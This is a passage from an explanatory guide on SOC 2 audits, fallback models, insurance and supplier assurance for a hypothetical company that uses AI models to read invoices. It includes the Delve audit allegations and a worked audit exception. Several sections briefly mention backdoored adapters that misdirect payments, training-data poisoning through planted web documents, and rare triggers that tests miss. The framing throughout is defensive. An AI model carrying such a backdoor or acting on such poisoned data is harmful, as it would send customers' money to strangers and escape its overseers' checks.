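A second model has different weights from the one it replaces and gives different answers, whereas a spare server runs the same software as the original and should give the same results.

The first difficulty is the prompt, because the company has probably spent months adding instructions to correct one model's mistakes, and the other model makes different ones. The format of the answers may differ too. If one model writes the due date as 2026-04-03 and the other as 03/04/2026, the accounting software may record a payment due in April as due in March, without an error message to alert anyone.

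Accuracy may also drop. If the primary model reads 95% of unusual invoices correctly and the fallback reads 90%, errors rise from 5 to 10 in every 100. The company might accept that for two days if a clerk checks each reading, but not for two months.

The fallback model may refuse work that the usual model accepts. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the general commercial version instead of the government one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic resolved the problem, but a company in the middle of an outage has little time to wait for a similar fix.

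Data terms can delay a switch to a fallback model longer than any technical problem. The fallback's supplier may store prompts for longer than the company has promised its customers. The company may also have agreed to give customers 30 days' notice before a new supplier handles their invoices, as OpenAI does for its own sub-processors. In that case, it can't lawfully switch during an outage unless it told customers about the fallback supplier at least 30 days earlier.

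Capacity needs planning as well. The Secure Controls Framework includes capacity planning for contingency operations. Model suppliers often give new accounts low limits on requests per minute, so an emergency account that the company has never used might handle only a fraction of the invoices. Sending a small share of everyday work to the fallback helps raise those limits and confirms that its key still works.

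However, a second hosted supplier means that one more outsider sees customers' bank details, the gateway holds another secret key, and the vendor inventory under CC9.2 gets another high-tier entry. The open-weight model avoids this because the invoices stay on the company's servers, though it will probably do worse on unusual layouts. A company that gets few invoices with unusual layouts may be better off with the open-weight model and a clerk.

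A new version from the same supplier is also worth testing. According to the California court, Claude models can't be updated like conventional software, so each new model completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, using prompts that mimic real work and comparing the answers with earlier baselines and human responses. The invoice company's 200 test invoices serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

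### What a fallback test should record

The company should test the fallback at least once a year, and again after changing either model or the prompt. The simplest test is to block the gateway's route to the hosted API during working hours without telling the engineers on duty. The table shows what the record of a test with a second hosted supplier might contain.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
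| How the test began | Route blocked at 10:00 |
| Time until someone noticed | 6 minutes, from the alert |
| Time until the fallback was reading invoices | 31 minutes |
| Model that answered | The dated name returned with each response |
| Accuracy on the 200 test invoices | 187 correct, against 191 for the usual model |
| Unusable answers | 4 dates in the wrong format, 1 refusal |
| Invoices lost or processed twice | None lost, 3 processed twice after switching back |
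| Data terms | Retention within the promise to customers, supplier already on the customers' list |
| Follow-up | Named engineer to fix the duplicates within two weeks |

The duplicates are easy to overlook because they appear only when the usual model returns. It may then process invoices that stayed in the queue after the fallback had read them, and a customer whose accounting software doesn't catch the duplicates could pay the same bill twice. The test should therefore continue until the company is back to normal.

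### Insurance

Cyber policies often cover income lost because a supplier's systems fail, under a heading such as "dependent business interruption". The wording varies, but cover typically starts only after a waiting period of several hours. With an eight-hour waiting period, the company could have 44 hours of downtime a year in two-hour outages and receive nothing.

This insurance is poorly suited to the other losses in this section. A supplier that retires a model on the announced date is exercising its contractual rights, so nothing has failed. Many policies exclude losses caused by government action. Some cover only suppliers that the policy names or that have a written contract with the company, and the adapter's author has no such contract.

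The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) advises companies to check both their cyber policies and their errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services, for exclusions specific to AI. The errors and omissions policy matters more to the invoice company, because a customer who paid the wrong account would probably claim for a professional mistake.

Insurers have been narrowing this sort of cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so the company has to read its own policy at every renewal. A company whose whole service is using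 a model to read invoices would be almost uninsured for its main risk under an exclusion as broad as Berkley's.

The company's most useful step is to put two or three concrete cases to its broker and ask for written answers. For example, would the policy pay if the hosted model were down for three days, or if a backdoored adapter sent a customer's money to a stranger? The answers, filed with the risk assessment, are also good evidence that the company considered insurance. The company needs the fallback whether or not the policy would pay, because a payout wouldn't process late invoices.

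### Proposed A1.3 in the 2027 draft

According to Fitzgerald, the AICPA's draft moves disruption planning to a proposed A1.3, in the Availability category, and drops the point on insurance. A new criterion, A1.4, would cover resilience and recovery testing. The numbering will cause confusion for a while, because the current A1.3 covers testing the recovery plan.

Availability would remain optional, so a company that reports only on security would no longer have a criterion devoted to disruption. Its auditor might still ask about outages when examining vendors under proposed CC8.1, since losing a supplier is a vendor risk. But the company could omit a fallback plan without failing a specific criterion, and its customers might not realise that the report had stopped covering disruption.

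The invoice company should choose the Availability category if the AICPA adopts the draft in this form. The company promises to process invoices within a working day, and customers who rely on that promise will want evidence that the company can keep it when a supplier fails. The category would add four criteria, including ones on capacity and recovery testing, so the audit would cost more. A company that doesn't promise its customers a particular speed has less reason to pay for this.

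With the change, the invoice company would also learn less about disruption from its suppliers' security-only reports than it does now. It would have to ask its server host, for example, for a report that includes Availability, or send the host its own questions about recovery times and past tests.

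## What a supplier's SOC 2 report does and does not show

The invoice company can't inspect its model supplier's data centre or question its engineers, but it can ask for the supplier's SOC 2 report. Large model suppliers give these reports to business customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A logo on the supplier's website doesn't replace the report. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) notes that examiners never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination. *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know*, from the same AICPA magazine, stresses that the report is not a certification.

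A Type 2 report opens with the auditor's opinion and a written statement from the supplier's management vouching for its controls. It then describes the system and lists the controls with the auditor's tests and results. Many reports end with information from the supplier that the auditor has not examined, such as its replies to exceptions.

The opinion should be unqualified, meaning the auditor found the description fair and the controls good enough to meet the criteria. A qualified opinion means the auditor reached that conclusion except for certain problems, which the opinion describes.

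### The product, the period and the categories

The company should first check that the report's system description includes the product it uses. OpenAI has described its Type 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, so the report does not cover an employee pasting an invoice into a personal ChatGPT account. A company that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock needs Amazon's report, because Amazon runs that service. A report may also leave out preview features until the supplier adds them to the examination.

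The period a SOC 2 report covers matters as much as the product it covers. A 2024 benchmark study of SOC reports, summarised on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by professional firms, found that auditors issued reports an average of 69.9 days after the period ended. At that average, a report covering 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 would arrive around 8 September 2026, and the next year's report around 8 September 2027. Just before the second report arrived, the newest tested evidence would be more than 14 months old.

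A model released in November 2026 would run for about ten months before any report covered it. Many controls, such as reviews of staff access, apply to the whole platform and probably carry over to a new model, but data retention may not. A report on a period that ended in May 2026 would describe Anthropic's storage rules before the June change.

Suppliers often cover the time since their last SOC 2 report period ended with a bridge letter, an unaudited statement by management that its controls haven't changed materially since then.

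The trust services categories in a report determine what the auditor examined. In 2025, OpenAI's public description of its report listed security and confidentiality but not processing integrity. If a supplier leaves out availability, the invoice company learns little about the supplier's recovery tests. A report that covers processing integrity would still give little assurance that a model's answers are correct, because the auditor judges controls against the supplier's own commitments, and model suppliers rarely promise correct answers.

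### Exceptions

An auditor can give an unqualified opinion and still list exceptions, so the invoice company has to read the test results too. Suppose the auditor checked 25 people who had left the model supplier and found that two had kept their access a week too long. The auditor may have decided that other controls made up for this, perhaps because the two accounts could not reach customer data. The invoice company should check whether those accounts could reach the logs that hold its invoices. If last year's report had the same exception, the supplier has probably not fixed the cause.

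An auditor cannot test some controls if nothing triggered them during the period. For example, if the supplier had no security incidents, the auditor could not test how it notifies customers of them. This is normal for one supplier, but Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), an article for companies that rely on these reports, advises readers to be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents.

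### Subservice organization or ordinary vendor

The invoice company also has to decide how to treat its model supplier in its own SOC 2 report. A vendor is a subservice organization if the company needs the vendor's controls, in combination with its own, to meet its commitments to customers, which is not the case for most vendors.

| Supplier | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server host | Subservice organization | The company relies on the host to guard the building and keep the power on |
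| Hosted API, unusual invoices | Probably a subservice organization | The promise of confidentiality depends on how the supplier protects and deletes invoices |
| Hosted API, marketing drafts | Vendor | No promise to customers depends on it |
| Tool server run by its supplier | Probably a subservice organization | The supplier stores the token for the mailbox |
| Tool server on the company's machine | Vendor | The supplier provides software but operates no controls for the company |
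| Adapter's publisher | Neither, on the narrow reading of "vendors" | The publisher operates no controls and has no agreement with the company |

The second row is open to argument. A company with zero data retention might call its model supplier an ordinary vendor, because the supplier keeps nothing. Zero retention does reduce the company's dependence on the supplier, but the supplier still decrypts every invoice to run the model, so a careless or dishonest employee there could in principle break the company's promise. A company that sent only invented test data to the API would have a much better case.

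If the supplier is an ordinary vendor, the company's SOC 2 report shows customers only how the company manages vendors in general, through the CC9.2 controls and tests. If the supplier is a subservice organization, the report's system description has to explain what the supplier does, which criteria depend on it, and whether the auditor examined its controls.

### Carve-out and inclusive reports

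Under the carve-out method, the company leaves the supplier's controls out of its own SOC 2 examination and describes the kinds of controls it assumes the supplier has. Accountants call these complementary subservice organization controls. For the hosted API, they might include restricting staff access to stored prompts and deleting logs on time.

Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them alongside the company's own. The supplier has to cooperate with the auditor and sign its own statement about its controls. A model supplier with many thousands of customers has little reason to do this for one invoice reader, so the company will almost certainly carve the supplier out.

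A supplier carved out of one SOC 2 report may in turn exclude its own suppliers from its report. OpenAI listed six cloud infrastructure providers in July 2026. If the invoice company and OpenAI both use the carve-out method, a customer who wanted tested evidence about every place an invoice might go could need eight reports: the invoice company's, OpenAI's and one from each cloud provider. Few customers will ask for all eight, and the invoice company's report would not include test results for the other seven organisations.

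The company still has to monitor a supplier it has carved out. A good way is to match each control it assumes to one in the supplier's report. Suppose it assumes that the supplier deletes API logs within 30 days. If the supplier's auditor tested that control and found no exceptions, the report supports the assumption. If the report covers deletion only when a customer closes its account, the company has found a gap. It can ask the supplier about ordinary logs, or stop promising its own customers a deletion date it can't back up.

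### Controls the supplier expects of its customers

Suppliers also list complementary user entity controls, which their customers must carry out for the supplier's controls to work. The benchmark study on Mondaq found an average of 12.5 per report, though it covered SOC 1 reports (on controls relevant to customers' financial reporting) as well as SOC 2 reports.

| The supplier expects customers to | What the invoice company would do |
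|---|---|
| Keep API keys secret and replace them after a leak | Store the key only in the gateway's secret store, and practise replacing it |
| Remove people who leave from the account | Add the developer site to its checklist for departing staff |
| Choose suitable storage settings | Approve endpoints by name, and block the others in the gateway |
| Report suspected misuse of the account | Name the person who contacts the supplier |

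A supplier's SOC 2 report may list complementary user entity controls, which the supplier expects its customers to operate. For example, if a customer leaves a former engineer's login active, that engineer can still get in even when the supplier's access controls operate exactly as the auditor described. A reader who skips this list may assume the supplier handles these controls when nobody does.

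### What lies outside the examination

The auditor doesn't measure how often the model reads an invoice correctly. Quality problems may not appear in the report, because the supplier only has to disclose incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or seriously breached its commitments. Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 made some answers worse, but Anthropic had probably not promised its customers a particular level of accuracy. If so, the faults would have to be disclosed only if an auditor attributed them to weak change controls.

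SOC 2 criteria don't require a supplier to show where its training data came from. A supplier could train a model on pirated books, serve it from a well-secured platform, and still receive a clean report.

A SOC 2 report is of limited use for ruling out backdoors. The auditor may have tested who can change the stored weights and whether a second person must approve a release, which is evidence against insider tampering. But an attacker can also poison the training data by planting documents on the public web, without accessing the supplier's systems.

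A SOC 2 auditor doesn't judge whether the model refuses dangerous requests or behaves well when it acts on its own. Developers publish their own test results on this with each major model, but the SOC 2 opinion doesn't cover them.

The report is even less useful for an open-weight model. A developer may offer the same model as a download and as a hosted service. If the invoice company downloads the model, the controls on the developer's hosting platform do not protect the company's invoices.

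### The allegations against Delve

Even within its scope, a report is only as reliable as the examination behind it. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, and advertised unusual speed. In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused it of faking the process.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) described opening a Delve account and finding policies, ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that had never happened, all ready to accept with a click. Delve's public "trust page" for the client listed security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions, that a few audit firms then signed them, and that more than 99% of recent clients had gone through two firms.

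According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and claimed that 493 were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed.

Delve denied the allegations. In its reply of 20 March, reported by TechInformed, it said that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks to find weaknesses). In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a malicious actor who, he said, had bought the service under false pretences, taken internal data and run a smear campaign. He also conceded that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times'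 *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator parted ways with Delve.

The allegation and the denial partly concern different things. A licensed, independent firm could have signed every report, as Delve maintains, even if somebody else wrote the conclusions. The important question is whether the auditors tested anything themselves. Delve's point that every compliance platform uses policy templates is fair, and templates would explain why many clients had the same policies, but not why conclusions were written before a client had submitted its evidence, if that happened.

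DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve. It also admits that its own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. By this account, some customers got the quick report they had paid for. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, saw the affair as a sign that the market had put speed ahead of working controls.

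LiteLLM, the maker of the gateway package, was one of the companies affected. It had advertised certification for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March, two days after the first malicious LiteLLM releases, that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would redo both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. He did not mention Delve. In September, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report.

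The March attackers got in through a compromised scanner and stolen publishing credentials, not because of a bad report. A careful auditor might have questioned how LiteLLM stored those credentials, or might not have looked at the build pipeline. The new report did not prevent the October attack. Depending on the audit's dates and boundary, the auditor may have been testing controls while the leaked key behind that attack still worked. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor checks whether a company's procedures generally operate, and one forgotten key can easily fall outside the sample.

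### What the AICPA has done about auditors

The AICPA says on its page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The page does not name Delve and reports no findings so far. The AICPA promises to act against its members if auditors broke professional standards, skipped peer review or lacked a licence, and it refers unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy and other authorities.

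The AICPA checks auditors through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine its work every three years (*Peer Review Summary*, 2025). A reviewer who read only one SOC 2 file could easily miss mass-produced reports, because a copied report looks normal until it is compared with another.

In May 2026, the AICPA issued guidance for peer reviewers who check audit firms' SOC 2 work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside SOC platforms and whether its timelines are plausible. If they see a raised risk, they will often pick about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would show that the firm hadn't adapted its work to each client. The reviewer should then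 normally classify the engagements as "nonconforming", which makes a deficiency in the firm's own peer review more likely and may lead to outside checks on its work.

AICPA staff planned that, from 1 June, they would contact review teams early when a firm performs SOC 2 work. Under a separate programme, a specialist checks some of the reviewers' conclusions.

These steps should catch crude copying if a peer review takes place. Reviews follow a three-year cycle, so a firm could issue hundreds of reports before its next review. Customers can't always see the results, because many firms may keep them out of the public file. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, searched 24,041 peer review records and could confirm 261 firms as SOC 2 auditors.

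The invoice company can itself look up the auditor's licence with the state board, ask for the latest peer review report, and read the tests for signs that they were written for this supplier. An auditor who never mentions model weights, prompts or API keys in a model supplier's report may have used a template. Tests that consist mostly of asking managers questions are another warning sign, according to the magazine's February article.

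### The argument over SOC 2's value

Critics of SOC 2 object to its structure as well as to bad auditors. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the examined company chooses its own auditor and decides which systems the report covers. It can leave out its weakest processes and time the review period to avoid months it knows were bad. Auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business, and Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination.

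RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the SOC 2 market to the accounting firm that collapsed after auditing Enron. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in that market, as do many of the auditors who complain about cheap competitors.

One argument for SOC 2 reports is that they improved on the older SAS 70 reports. Under SAS 70, Zeltser explains, the provider chose which controls to include and the auditor examined only those. SOC 2 added fixed criteria and required management to make a formal written statement. The auditor also has something to lose. State boards license accountants, and Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that accountants can be liable for false claims others make on their behalf if they endorse them. The auditor also tests evidence, whereas a supplier that fills in a security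 questionnaire is assessing itself.

The defence is strongest on that last point, because even a narrow report gives the invoice company tested evidence that it could not collect itself. The objection about choosing the auditor also applies to financial audits, since companies hire and pay their financial auditors too. In the United States, however, a federal regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies, while SOC 2 auditors are overseen only through peer review and by the state boards.

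The critics are right about the boundary, but a careful company can partly correct for this weakness by comparing the boundary in the system description with the service it buys. It can't check the auditor's diligence this way, because diligence leaves few traces in the finished report. That makes the Delve allegations more troubling than an ordinary dispute over scope.

### Other evidence an AI supplier can offer

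ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers areas such as data, suppliers, responsibility for AI and the assessment of AI's effects. An outside certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard addresses AI more directly than SOC 2 does, and its controls include recording where data came from. The certificate shows that a management system exists, not that a given model is accurate or free of backdoors, and customers don't normally get test results with it.

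The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, lists 243 controls in 18 areas. For each control, it indicates whether the cloud provider, the model provider, the application developer or someone else is responsible, which helps a company find tasks that everybody assumed another party was doing. A supplier can publish its answers to a matching questionnaire, but they are the supplier's own account unless an outside party checks them.

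AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insuring them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it involves both testing the agent and examining procedures. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the AICPA had joined the company in an assurance certification. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, but it is too new for its certificates to have much of a record. An insurer has a good reason to want strict tests, since it pays when an agent fails, but a company promoting a standard also wants many customers to adopt it. The certification would probably suit the invoice company's email agent better than a base model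 that thousands of applications use differently.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. The requirement has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits, how to integrate it, and the type and provenance of its training data. Providers may protect trade secrets, so customers are unlikely to get a full list of datasets. Many free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The adapter's publisher would therefore probably not have to give the invoice company this documentation.

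| Evidence | Who checks it | What it adds to a SOC 2 report | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | How the supplier governs its AI work, including data | Behaviour of a particular model |
| AI Controls Matrix questionnaire | The supplier itself, unless an outsider reviews it | Who is responsible for each AI control | Whether the controls work |
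| AIUC-1 certificate | Outside auditor and testers | Tests of an agent's behaviour | Rare triggers, training data |
| EU model documentation | Regulators may request or enforce it | Limits of the model, outline of its training data | Trade secrets, exempt models |

None of these documents would tell the invoice company how many of its invoices the model misreads. Its weekly test of 200 invoices would.

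A small company doesn't need to collect all four. For the hosted API, it should probably start with the SOC 2 report, because its largest risk is how the supplier handles invoices, and then ask for the EU documentation, which has the most direct information about the model. It might add AIUC-1 when it next chooses a supplier for the email tool. If a supplier offers an ISO certificate but refuses to share its SOC 2 report, the company should ask why, since the certificate won't list the exceptions found in the SOC 2 audit.

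### The draft description criteria

The AICPA has separate criteria for the system description, and these largely determine what a supplier must disclose. There are nine. They cover:

1. the services the company provides;
2. its main commitments to customers;
3. the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data;
4. serious incidents;
5. the relevant trust services criteria and the controls that meet them;
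6. the controls it expects of customers;
7. subservice organizations;
8. any criteria that don't apply, with reasons;
9. in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period.

The list does not include models by name, so a supplier can describe "the software that runs the API" without identifying the model versions behind it, and an auditor might accept this. The invoice company could describe its application as a document-processing service without mentioning the adapter or the public dataset, and its customers would then have no reason to ask about them. Whether a change of model in March counted as significant would depend on whether anyone thought it affected the company's commitments.

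The AICPA is seeking comments on an update to these criteria, as CPA Practice Advisor reported on 17 November 2026. The existing nine apply until the AICPA adopts a new version. Requiring AI suppliers to name the models in the system and the outside parties that run them would help readers more than another general statement about governance, because readers could then check whether the examined system is the one they use. Defining when a model change is significant would also help.

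The current criteria allow a company to disclose this voluntarily. The invoice company could add a short table to its own system description that lists the hosted model by its dated name, the open-weight model and its adapter, and the dates it changed any of them. The auditor would then have to consider whether the table was accurate, and a customer could see that the model reading its invoices in May was not the one the company had tested in January.

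## How an auditor tests these controls

The invoice company's customers learn about its supply-chain controls from its SOC 2 report, in which the auditor describes the tests and their results. Most of these controls fall outside CC9.1 and CC9.2, so a customer who reads only the results for those two criteria will miss them.

### Where OWASP's mitigations belong

The table places OWASP's ten mitigations under the current criteria that fit them best, based on the wording in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Some auditors would place a few of them differently.

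| OWASP mitigation | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vet suppliers and their terms, and keep checking for changes | CC9.2 | Vendor risk |
| Scan components for vulnerabilities and patch them | CC7.1, CC8.1 | Scans find new flaws, and a patch is a change |
| Red-team a model before choosing it | CC8.1 | Testing before implementation |
| Keep a signed bill of materials | CC6.1, CC7.1 | Inventory of information assets, detection of unknown components |
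| Keep an inventory of licences | CC3.2, or CC9.2 if there is an agreement | General risk assessment, or compliance requirements for vendors |
| Use verifiable sources, and check signatures and hashes | CC6.8, CC7.1 | Keeping out unauthorised software, detecting altered files |
| Monitor shared development environments | CC6.3, CC7.2 | Limits on access, monitoring for anomalies |
| Test supplied models and data for anomalies | CC8.1, CC7.2 | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards |
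| Set a patching policy and use maintained APIs and models | CC8.1, and CC9.1 if a retired model would stop the service | Change management, business disruption |
| Encrypt models on devices and check their integrity | CC6.1, CC6.7 | Encryption of stored data, protection of mobile devices |

Of the ten mitigations OWASP lists for LLM03, only vetting suppliers belongs mainly to CC9.2. The list doesn't include a fallback model, so a company that followed only that list would have little to show an auditor under CC9.1.

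The AICPA wrote the guidance under CC6, CC7 and CC8 for ordinary software, but much of it fits models. One point under CC6.8 covers scanning information assets the company receives for malware before putting them on its network, which would apply to a downloaded adapter. A point under CC7.1 suggests monitoring critical files for unauthorised changes, which would reveal a swapped weights file.

The 2022 revision added guidance on patches, which matters most for the gateway package. *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, a presentation by the accounting firm BDO, lists "Manages Patch Changes" under CC8.1 among the notable changes. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, describes the process as promptly identifying, testing, approving and verifying patches.

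### Inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance

An auditor can test a control in four ways. A control at the invoice company illustrates how much each can establish. The company's application holds any invoice whose bank account differs from the one the payee last used, and a clerk then confirms the account.

In an inquiry, the auditor asks the clerks what they do when an account changes, but a clerk may describe the procedure perfectly without having followed it. In an observation, the auditor watches a clerk deal with a held invoice. This shows that the clerk can do it properly while being watched, but not that they do so at other times.

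Inspection means reading the records, such as the list of held invoices and the notes on who released each one and how they confirmed the account. The auditor can inspect records from any date in the period if the company kept them. Re-performance means repeating the control. For example, the auditor could submit a test invoice with a changed account number and see whether the application holds it.

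KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns against the "test of one", in which the auditor checks one instance of a control and concludes that it worked all year. A single security alert shows that the monitoring tool was running, but not that staff consistently resolved its alerts. KPMG sells SOC 2 examinations and competes with cheaper firms, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

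One test can still be enough for an automated control, because software that holds one changed account should hold the others too. The auditor then has to confirm that nobody altered the software or switched the check off during the period. KPMG makes this point about code repositories, where someone can turn the rules that protect the main branch off and on again.

Controls that depend on people are harder to test without written records. In ACA Group's survey, 60% of financial firms had ongoing human review of AI outputs, but only 38% had a formal programme to test or validate them.

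### The CC9 tests in a published report

QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 2 report covering March 2025 to February 2026. QuesTek sells software for designing materials. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, examined only the security category and excluded the controls at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which host the software. The table shows the nine controls under CC9.1 and CC9.2.

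| Criterion | QuesTek's control | What the auditor inspected |
|---|---|---|
| CC9.1 | Formal process for evaluating risks | The risk strategy policy |
| CC9.1 | Disaster recovery plan | A policy on roles in security incidents |
| CC9.1 | Copies of production data in several data-centre zones | The replication settings |
| CC9.1 | Cyber insurance | The insurance |
| CC9.1 | Annual test of continuity and disaster recovery | The test |
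| CC9.1 | Incident response plan | The plan |
| CC9.2 | Directory of key vendors and their agreements | The compliance platform, Drata |
| CC9.2 | Directory of vendors' compliance reports, with a yearly review for critical vendors | Drata, the review documents and the vendors' reports |
| CC9.2 | Vendor management policy | The policy |

The auditor tested by inspection only and noted no exceptions. Inspection is a sensible way to confirm that a company has insurance. It is weaker evidence about the replication settings, because the auditor does not mention checking whether they stayed the same all year. The test of the yearly vendor review is the most useful to customers, since the auditor read both the reviews and the reports that QuesTek had reviewed.

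QuesTek's system description covers due diligence on each material IT vendor, including its financial viability, and monitoring of vendors' service levels, but none of the CC9.2 tests examined either.

During the period, one of QuesTek's outside IT providers stopped sending its required monthly reports and then closed down. QuesTek missed its own deadlines for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 of 46 critical ones. The auditor recorded this as an exception to a vulnerability scanning control, under the risk assessment criteria. A vendor that performs badly and then fails is a risk under both CC9.1 and CC9.2, yet the auditor noted no exceptions under either. QuesTek may not have classed the provider as critical, or its yearly review may not have covered providers without a compliance report.

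The auditor also found that two of four sampled former employees had kept their access for more than one business day after leaving, and that one of six high-risk systems had weaker password settings than QuesTek's policy required. The opinion was still unqualified, and it gives no reason.

### The invoice company's examination

Suppose the invoice company has a Type 2 examination for the year ending 30 June. The table has one line for each component except the hosted API, which has two because the company could lose the service or get bad answers from it.

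| Component | Risk | Control as written | Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API, accuracy | The model begins to misread invoices | Every Monday an engineer runs the 200 test invoices, and opens a ticket if a run and its repeat both have 16 or more errors (CC9.2) | 52 weekly results, tickets | Inspect 10 weeks and re-score one run | No exceptions |
| Hosted API, loss of service | An outage delays invoices beyond one working day | Once a year the operations manager blocks the hosted model, switches to the fallback and records the results (CC9.1) | Test record, gateway log | Inspect both and compare the times | No exceptions |
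| Open-weight model | Someone swaps the model file | Production servers load only files whose hash is on the approved list (CC6.8) | Server settings and their history | Inspect the history and try to load an altered file | No exceptions |
| Adapter | A new version misreads invoices or has a backdoor | Before a new or rebuilt model goes into production, it reads 1,000 past invoices, and an engineer who did not build it approves the results (CC8.1) | Deployment log, test results, approvals | Inspect all 4 model changes | 1 exception |
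| Invoice dataset | Poisoned examples, unsuitable licence | Before the company trains on a new dataset, an engineer records its source, hash and licence, and a clerk checks 200 labels (CC8.1) | Register entry, clerk's checklist | None, because the company adopted no new dataset | Not tested |
| Gateway package | A malicious release steals the API key | Builds install only the versions and hashes in the lock file, and a second engineer approves each change to it (CC6.8, CC8.1) | Build settings, 30 update requests | Inspect 10 requests and run a build with a wrong hash | No exceptions |
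| Tool server | The server copies or sends email it should not | Each month the head of security compares the mail service's log with the emails the application requested, and resolves differences within five working days (CC7.2) | 12 monthly comparisons | Inspect 4 and repeat one from the original logs | No exceptions |

"No exceptions" in the first line means the company ran its weekly test and followed up on the results. It doesn't mean the hosted model was accurate. If the model had failed the test every week and the engineer had opened a ticket each time, the auditor would still have reported no exceptions.

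Nothing triggered the dataset control. QuesTek's report has similar entries for new contractors, because QuesTek hired none during the period. These entries do not count as passes.

### An adapter updated without review

The company's ticket system showed three model changes during the year, each with test results and an approval, but the deployment log showed four. An auditor who started from the tickets would have missed the fourth.

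The missing change was made on 12 March, after LedgerLab published a new version of the adapter that read handwritten dates better. An engineer rebuilt the company's model with it, tried a few invoices, added the new model's hash to the approved list and put the model into production. Nobody tested the model on the 1,000 past invoices, and no second engineer approved the change. The model was still in use when the auditor compared the two records in July.

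The file-hash control worked as written but did not stop this. The servers loaded the new model because its hash was on the list.

#### Cause

The auditor would want to know whether one person had made a mistake or the procedure was weak. Here it was both. The engineer knew the rule, but the company's software opened a ticket automatically only when someone changed code, and the adapter was a weights file in a separate store. The engineer could also edit the approved list alone.

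According to Wolf & Company, the revised guidance calls for separating duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Baker Tilly recommends documenting all model updates and retraining through formal change management. The invoice company's policy included both practices, but its software enforced neither.

A company could avoid this exception by accident, through the wording of its control. QuesTek's code review control covers "application code changes", which suits its business. If the invoice company had copied that wording, the control would not have covered the adapter, and the auditor would have had no exception to report. Customers would have been worse off, because the gap would have existed all year without anyone recording it.

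#### Other controls that cover the risk

The worst outcome of a bad adapter is a payment to the wrong account. The hold on changed bank accounts covers that risk without depending on the model. The auditor can rely on the hold only after testing it for the months when the unreviewed model was running. The auditor inspects the application's settings history to confirm that the hold stayed on, reads the records for some held invoices, and submits an invoice with a changed account.

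The hold does not protect against a wrong amount or due date. To check for those errors, the company could run the 1,000 past invoices through the March model in July. If the model gets 997 completely right, against 996 for the previous version, that is good evidence that the update did not make errors on ordinary invoices more common. The test would not reveal a rare trigger, but it would not have done so in March either. The exception stays in the report because the control was supposed to catch a bad version before customers' invoices went through it.

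#### Management's response

The company can explain itself in the part of the report that the auditor does not examine. QuesTek's responses there give an immediate fix, a root cause and a way to prevent a recurrence. The invoice company might write that on 20 July it removed engineers' permission to edit the approved list, and that the deployment tool now adds a hash only after a second engineer approves the test results.

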